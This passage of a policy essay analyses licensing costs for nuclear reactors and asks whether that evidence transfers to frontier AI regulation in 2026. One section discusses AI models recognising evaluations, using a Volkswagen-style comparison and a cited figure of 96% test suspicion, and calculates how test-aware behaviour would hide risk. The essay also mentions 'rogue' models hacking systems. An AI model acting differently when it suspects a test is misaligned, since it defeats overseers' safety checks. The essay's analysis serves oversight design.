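Application fees are easy to find but can be a small part of the cost of licensing. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a 2026 series on American nuclear policy, puts the fees for a new reactor at $50–100 million before construction begins and the average review at six years. At 7% interest, a finished $10 billion plant standing idle would cost its owner $700 million a year, so the fees equal one or two months of such a delay.

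Most of a plant's $10 billion price is still unspent while the regulator reviews the application. If the company has spent $200 million by then, a six-year wait costs it about $100 million in interest. The same wait with a finished plant would cost $5 billion. An estimate that applies the interest rate to the price of the whole plant could overstate the company's interest cost fiftyfold. For a finished plant, adding all the lost electricity sales to the interest would count part of the loss twice, because those sales would have paid the interest.

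Fees can also change without any change in the cost to society. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has now capped many of its fees, according to its *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty and Lower Barriers* (2026). This helps applicants, but society saves only if the reviews take less work, because otherwise someone else pays the rest of the cost.

The cost of lost competition is easy to overstate. Suppose licensing keeps out rivals, so a product's price rises from $100 to $102 and sales fall from 100 million a year to 98 million. Buyers pay sellers an extra $196 million, which is a transfer and not a loss to society. If the old price just covered the cost of production, society loses only about $2 million, the value above that price that buyers would have gotten from the lost sales. Subtracting the full $196 million would turn the example's net saving of $50 million into a loss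 of $146 million.

The loss is larger if the excluded firms would have had lower costs or better products. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) describes how the paperwork for nuclear-grade parts discourages many manufacturers from making them. Reinforcing steel for a reactor is the same material that other builders use, but it needs far more documentation and testing. Part of the extra price pays for this compliance work, and part reflects the shortage of suppliers. An analyst who counts the whole price difference as compliance and then adds the shortage as lost competition counts the shortage twice.

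### Harm that moves elsewhere

If each life is valued at $10 million, five extra deaths a year in another industry would cancel the example's $50 million net saving. Some of the best evidence on displaced harm comes from Germany and Japan, which closed nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. These were closures, not licensing decisions, but a licence that delays a reactor or makes it more expensive can displace harm in the same ways.

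Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and two more by 2017. The reason was the political response to Fukushima, not a change in the plants' economics. But renewable power was growing quickly at the time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have misled. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used machine learning to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They based the predictions on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits.

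Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Total coal generation hardly changed between 2010 and 2017, but it would have been lower with the reactors running. Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They had estimated about $12 billion in a 2020 working paper, so the estimate is sensitive to data and method.

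Deschenes (2022) acknowledges in *Out of phase* that the benefits of closing reactors, such as fewer accidents and less waste, are hard to measure. A break-even calculation can still compare the accident losses avoided with the cost of the phase-out. The world has had about one nuclear accident a year costing more than $20 million, among roughly 400 reactors, so ten reactors would have one every 40 years. Even at $20.5 billion per accident, the highest average that Wheatley and colleagues calculated, the expected loss would be about $500 million a year, around a sixth of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost. The calculation leaves out waste, and German reactors may differ from the world average, but either would have to make a very large difference to reverse the result.

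The estimate works out to roughly €270 million to €730 million a year for each gigawatt of nuclear capacity that Germany closed. If licensing delayed a one-gigawatt reactor by a year and similar coal plants filled the gap, the displaced harm could be that large, but it would be far smaller if wind farms did. An analyst therefore has to know what the delayed product would have replaced.

Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Japan by the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, which found that the closures raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. Licensing could have a similar effect if firms passed on their compliance costs. But an analyst who has already counted the heating that people gave up should add the deaths only to the extent that households underestimated the danger of a cold home. The amount they were willing to pay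 for heating already reflected whatever danger they recognized.

### How much licensing added to the cost of reactors

According to IFP, American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost at most $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New requirements often applied to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

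Pielke also emphasises changes during construction. Reactors unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. However, projects already late or in trouble were more likely to be unfinished then, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the rules that followed the accident.

The effect of licensing varied between countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less in many of the other countries than in the United States, and fell in some. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) argues that costs rose from the 1970s onwards in every country except South Korea, whose figures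 came from its own utility and were not independently audited. It also criticises the use of "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction and so leave out much of the cost of delay. These objections weaken the claim that reactors need not become more expensive, but the American increase is still unusually large, even though all seven countries regulated their reactors.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the cost increase for one standard reactor design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Regulation caused some of that increase, but so did poor management. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time.

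Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the causes of rising costs in more detail for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction. IFP applies this 30% to whole plants, but the part of the containment that the researchers analysed made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost. The 30% also leaves out some effects of safety rules on the building, because safety was one reason for redesigning it.

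A newer estimate covers the whole plant but relies more on assumptions. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) modelled the difference between a well-run American reactor project of 1987 and a typical one. The typical project took 26 months longer and cost $1.31 billion more. The paper attributed 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the extra time to the regulator, but it assumed that the regulator caused all the rework due to unfinished designs. It also used an interest rate of 4%, well below the rates of the 1980s, which understates the cost of delay. The 22% leaves out the ordinary cost of complying with safety rules, because the well-run project had to meet them too.

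The regulator's share is about $290 million per reactor. Spread over 40 years at 4%, that is about $15 million a year, or $30 million in early-2010s prices. If licensing had halved the rate of core melts to its historical level, and each melt cost as much as Fukushima, licensing would have saved about $25 million per reactor each year, slightly less than the disruption cost. That estimate is probably too high for an average core melt, though it excludes anything worse than Fukushima. Because much of the cost came from changing the rules during construction, these figures support settling the requirements beforehand more than abolishing the licence.

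The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, had both kinds of problem. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the design, the NRC made the company change it to withstand an aircraft strike. But a government report that Pielke cites traced the overruns to incomplete engineering, late deliveries, faulty components and inexperienced workers. Safety regulation probably explains a substantial part of the rise in American costs since the 1960s, but none of these studies isolates its share, and the licence alone must account for less.

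### Checks for a published estimate

1. Find out what the estimate compares licensing with. A lighter review, an inspection and no rules at all give very different savings.
2. Look for the same money under two headings, such as a fee that appears in both compliance and administration, and take out transfers.
3. See how much money was tied up during the delay, and whether the licence or something else caused it.
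4. Calculate the break-even reduction and compare it with the whole range of the measured effect, including the low end.
5. Recalculate with a larger worst case, and again on the assumption that licensing does nothing to prevent it.
6. Ask what people used while the product was unavailable or too expensive, and how many that harmed.

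## Whether the evidence carries over to AI

American law does not require a licence to release an advanced AI model, but in June 2026 the federal government took two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. Nobody yet has the records to calculate how much loss such interventions prevent. A first estimate has to use evidence from aircraft, reactors, medicines and other licensed industries, and it should include only findings whose conditions also hold for AI.

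### What is proposed and what is in force

The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for regulating them in *Frontier AI Regulation*, arguing that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, reporting to show the government what developers are doing, and a means of enforcement, such as licensing or an authority that could punish violations. They doubted that voluntary certification would be enough, but also warned that over-regulation could stifle innovation.

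Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a firmer proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse their release. Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic would itself need approval. Amodei had earlier preferred disclosure laws, because rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the most important ones.

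Three US states have passed AI disclosure laws, but none requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out its law to affect AI rules elsewhere.

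The federal system is harder to classify. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review, described in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models the review covers. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

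Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared it for broad launch on 8 July.

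The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model but fears that a president could use secret approvals to reward allies and punish critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

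CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised its review framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service, and not open models, which anyone can download. It also does not clearly define a national security risk.

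Others want the industry to run the system. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the broker-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a federal regulator's supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Review would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States, and would then work as a licence.

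The administration has moved toward industry self-regulation. In late September, six developers signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force followed in October, and its head may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) largely welcomes a voluntary path to self-regulation, while *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) would give industry bodies only a narrow role. The nuclear industry's experience fits Steele's view better, because the industry's own inspection body worked alongside a regulator that could close plants.

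### The conditions behind the earlier findings

Each of the earlier results relied on features of its industry that AI may lack:

| Condition | Earlier evidence that relied on it | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The product is definable | Stent trials tested the device that doctors later used | Partly, because models are easy to modify |
| People know how it fails | Lighter rules did little visible harm for familiar devices | For some risks |
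| Tests predict behaviour in use | Large trials showed which stents worked | Doubtful |
| There are many similar units and a record of losses | Researchers compared hundreds of workplaces and thousands of ships | No |
| Withdrawal contains the harm | Grounding the 737 MAX prevented further crashes | For closed models, in part |
| The authority can judge the product | The FAA approved a system on the 737 MAX that it did not understand | Only in some areas |
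| The developer can pay for harm | Large device makers responded most to the threat of lawsuits | Not for a catastrophe |
| Review is faster than change | A stent stayed on sale long enough to repay a long trial | Only for short reviews |

### A product that keeps changing

Carpenter and Ezell think drug licensing works partly because a medicine is a particular molecule, and the regulator knows which company is responsible for it. An AI model is less stable, because a company can train it further for a new purpose or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can alter the risk, so the regulator has to decide which changes need a new approval. It may also be unable to combine incident reports from different versions of a model the way the FDA combines reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug.

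Companies that offer AI models to the public don't always build them. They can add or remove safeguards, but may lack the information to test the result properly. Licensing only the original developer would leave those changes unreviewed.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It argues that aviation-style approval suits AI because developers build frontier models in a fairly standard way, and few can afford to. Its proposed process has four stages:

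1. Before training a model that will use more than a set amount of computing power, the developer gets permission. It has to describe the model, forecast its abilities and show that its security is adequate.
2. During training, the authority writes a list of safety requirements, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the authority checks the results.
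4. If the model passes, the authority issues a document that sets the conditions for using it and the precautions that must continue afterwards.

Licensing that starts before training addresses a problem that Carpenter and Ezell also raise. An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without harming anyone, but thieves could copy an unreleased model and use it, so a licence that applied only to sales would come too late.

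The computing-power threshold is a weak point, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that now needs the threshold amount of computing power would need only a ninth of it two years later. A fixed threshold would miss that model, and setting it much lower would cover many harmless ones. Computing power is still useful for finding developers who don't report themselves because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, the owners of large data centres may be able to see big training runs.

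*Certified Safe* also cites the tiny number of deaths on American airlines as proof of the FAA's success, but that record cannot show how much certification contributed.

AI changes quickly, which limits what a safety review can do. The best length for additional American stent trials was 16–17 months, but an AI trial that long would probably end after newer models had replaced the one it tested. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had Mythos 5 by June. Amodei similarly warns that large numbers of AI-designed drugs could overwhelm regulators, who now take seven or eight years over each drug. A 30-day review avoids being overtaken by new models, but it would miss anything that takes testers longer to find.

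### Tests that a model may recognise

Drug regulators know that they should look for liver damage, how to measure it and how it affects patients. Carpenter and Ezell see no comparable indicators for a catastrophe caused by AI. Experts can name some possible disasters but cannot assign them probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

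Some dangers are easier to test for than others. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network, the licensing authority has good evidence that it could help attackers. It is harder to test whether the model would use that ability against its developer's wishes, because the result is reliable only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards.

A test can fail badly when a product can detect it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed. Cars sold in the United States need no safety approval before sale, but they need an exhaust emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen obtained these certificates for diesel cars from 2009 to 2015. According to the EPA's *Notice of Violation* (2015), the cars' software used clues such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect an official test, and only then switched on the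 full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The discrepancy was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust from cars in ordinary driving.

AI models may also recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends.

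Volkswagen designed its software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also not evidence that it changed its behaviour. All of these cases really were tests, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so just as often there, the suspicion cannot make its behaviour safer in tests than in use.

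Tests will understate a model's risk if it behaves better when it suspects a test and suspects one more often in testing than in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 5% of ordinary ones, testers will see dangerous behaviour about 1.4% of the time and the public nearly 10% of the time, so the authority would underestimate the risk sevenfold. Testers could look only at the cases that raised no suspicion, but 1,000 tests would produce only about 40 of these, with around four failures, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways.

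The remedy for car exhaust was to test it on the road as well as in the laboratory, which the European Union has required for new car models since 2017. The equivalent for AI would be monitoring models in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest examining a model's internal workings, which depends less on how the model behaves during a test, though they are unsure how well this works for large models. An authority that relied on behavioural tests alone could approve a dangerous model even if the developer was honest.

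### Few models and few recorded losses

Everyone who uses an AI model is exposed to the same flaws, just as every 737 MAX had the same faulty design, so a model with millions of users is not equivalent to millions of independent aircraft or reactors. The number of different models may therefore matter more than the number of users when estimating how often a model causes a disaster. If 20 models each ran for a year without a disaster, the yearly risk per model could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

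Smaller incidents are more common. The Center for American Progress refers to numerous recently disclosed cases of "rogue" models hacking computer systems. These could serve as precursor events, but there is no established risk model, like those for nuclear plants, of how a computer break-in by an AI system could lead to a large loss.

New reporting laws, such as New York's, will also create detection bias, so researchers need to know how much people used each model, how serious each incident was, and whether the developer would have disclosed it without the law.

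### Whether a withdrawal would work

The export controls of June 2026 showed that a government can withdraw a closed model quickly. Users reach such a model through the developer's computers, so the developer can cut off every user at once. A drug recall is slower because the drug is already in people's homes.

But withdrawing the model does not undo harm already done. It cannot recover stolen data or make people forget instructions for a weapon. It also does not affect copies that someone stole earlier. Withdrawing an open model barely works, because people who downloaded it can keep using it and passing it on.

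These differences affect how much testing should come before release. If a model would cause only minor, reversible harm, the authority can approve it early and learn from its use. If it could cause a catastrophe within a month, being able to withdraw it helps much less, and reviewers have to find the problem before release.

### Who can judge a model, and who can pay

The government has some knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. This knowledge supports giving the government a role in judging whether a model could help attackers, though developers usually know more about how they trained the model and why it behaves as it does.

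The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the experts who can test frontier models increasingly work for private companies. Developers also decide how much access to give evaluators for each release. A licensing authority could therefore come to rely on the companies it regulates, as the FAA relied on Boeing when it delegated certification work to the company. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

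Industry funding would pay for more testers but could compromise their independence. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to the funding of credit-rating agencies before 2008, when the firms whose securities they rated paid them. It recommends that only money from outside the industry fund the writing of safety standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment.

Liability gives developers some reason to be careful, but even a very large one can be judgement-proof. A developer with $50 billion in assets that caused a loss as big as Fukushima's $166 billion could pay less than a third of it. Someone who modified an open model might be able to pay almost nothing. Victims of a cyberattack might not be able to find out which model the attacker used. Compulsory insurance could help, but without a record of losses, insurers would have little basis for setting premiums.

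### What gradual regulation could achieve

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that AI may not yet meet the conditions for drug-style approval, though they do not think such approval is impossible. They see enforcement and the lack of good indicators of catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacles. They suggest starting with lighter rules and learning from them, which is also how drug regulation developed. In 1906 the US government gained powers to inspect medicines and remove them from the market. Stricter laws followed in 1938 and 1962, as clinical trials and statistics improved.

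Registration and incident reports could likewise help an AI authority learn what to test. Researchers could then look for early signs of serious risk, much as the FDA accepts early signs of benefit under accelerated approval. But follow-up takes effort even in an established regime. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

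The gradual approach could fail if the first disaster is one from which society cannot easily recover, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. Drug regulation improved after deaths that were terrible but limited in number. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely within a few years therefore have good reason to accept an imperfect licence now rather than wait for better tests, as they could if they expected decades of smaller failures first.

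*Certified Safe* identifies much the same obstacles, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon to build the regime. Its most urgent recommendations are to improve tests, specify what makes a model safe enough to release, and track large training runs better. This work was still far from complete by 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal contained much more on overriding state laws than on measurement, thresholds or who would assess the models. These gaps are a strong reason to fund testing, whether or not licensing follows.

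### Competition, open models and foreign rivals

Critics fear that licensing would protect the largest developers. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* argues that licensing could become a barrier to new firms, while standards that emerge from practice would adapt more easily. Evidence from medical devices supports this concern, since lighter rules there increased submissions most among the least experienced companies.

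The secret federal framework makes the problem worse, because a small company cannot prepare for requirements that only its larger rivals have seen. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know which models the rules cover.

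Much of this disadvantage comes from the secrecy rather than from review itself. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the most sensitive tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or ability, so that developers can tell whether they need a review. A high threshold would also spare most small firms. But a small firm with a dangerous model should still be reviewed, because it is the least able to pay for the harm.

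Open models let outside researchers study them closely and let people use them without depending on one company's permission. But their release is irreversible, and the OECD advises governments to consider a licence in such cases. The federal framework excludes open models, so its review covers only the models that are easiest to withdraw. If an open model had the same dangerous abilities as a closed one, reviewing only the closed one would achieve little.

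American free-speech law may limit the government's power to restrict open models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But they classify restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. A narrow rule with clear criteria and access to a court would be easier to defend than the present informal system.

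Foreign competition is the strongest of these objections, because an AI model can cause harm in countries where it is not sold. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on release could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Suppose licensing halves the risk from American models, but some users switch to foreign models three times as dangerous as the American ones were before licensing. Total risk falls only if fewer than a fifth of users switch.

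Countries sometimes copy stricter rules instead of competing to offer the weakest ones. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation moved towards American standards, and that many observers now consider it stricter. The United States could also require foreign developers to pass the same review before selling there. But that rule would not stop a foreign criminal from attacking American computers with an unlicensed model, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines.

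### What transfers best, and what to measure next

The arguments that depend least on a particular technology transfer best to AI. A developer that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it, whatever its product is. An authority that does not understand a product will approve some dangerous versions, as happened with the 737 MAX. Vioxx is a reason to keep looking for harm after approval, and this matters more for AI because models may recognise when they are being tested.

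The finding that premarket testing is most valuable for new and uncertain devices applies only partly to AI. Frontier models are new and uncertain, but the stent trials were valuable because they predicted how well stents would work in patients, and testing models would be valuable in the same way only if it predicted how they behave in use. Percentages from other industries, such as the 9% fall in workplace injuries or the 7–8% fall in maternal deaths, cannot be used to predict how many AI disasters a licence would prevent.

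A first estimate for AI would need records that an authority could begin collecting now:

| Record | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Dangerous faults that reviewers found and the developer had missed | Whether review changes what developers release |
| Test results for each version, matched with later incidents | Whether tests predict behaviour in use |
| Incidents and near misses, with severity and amount of use | How often models cause harm |
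| Dates when each model was ready, submitted and released | The cost of delay |
| Developers' assets and insurance | How much of a loss they could pay for |

Having two teams test the same model separately could give an early estimate of how many faults reviewers miss. Suppose one team finds 20 dangerous faults and the other finds 15, with ten found by both. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so if the teams work independently, it probably found about half of all the faults. That implies a total of about 30, of which the teams together found 25 and missed about five. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same difficult faults.

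If the developer had already found 20 of the 25 known faults, the review added the other five. If each of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, fixing all five would save an expected $50 million. The 1 in 1,000 is the least reliable number in that calculation, and records of near misses could improve it.

A comparison group will be hard to find. The new state laws are unlikely to provide one, because a developer usually releases the same model throughout the country. New York's $500 million revenue threshold determines which firms must report, but there may be too few firms near it to compare. The federal framework covers closed models but not open ones, so a difference-in-differences study might have been possible, but outsiders cannot tell which closed models the government reviewed. Publishing a list of the reviewed models would help both researchers and small developers.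 An authority could also randomly choose which low-risk updates get an extra week of testing and see whether those updates later cause fewer incidents.

Until such data exist, a break-even calculation can show which assumptions matter. Suppose a new model is worth $20 million a day more to its users and developer than the model it replaces. A review that delays it by 30 days costs $600 million, plus $50 million for the tests. The share of the expected loss that the review has to prevent depends on the risk:

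| Chance that release causes a disaster | Cost of the disaster | Expected loss | Break-even share with a 30-day delay | Break-even share with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | More than 100% | 50% |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | 65% | 5% |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 6.5% | 0.5% |

The last column applies if reviewers work while the developer is preparing the release. Even a modestly effective review would then be worthwhile in the second and third rows. But according to Axios, companies were encouraged to submit models as close to their final form as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better picture of the product people will use, but it leaves less time to do the review without delaying the release.
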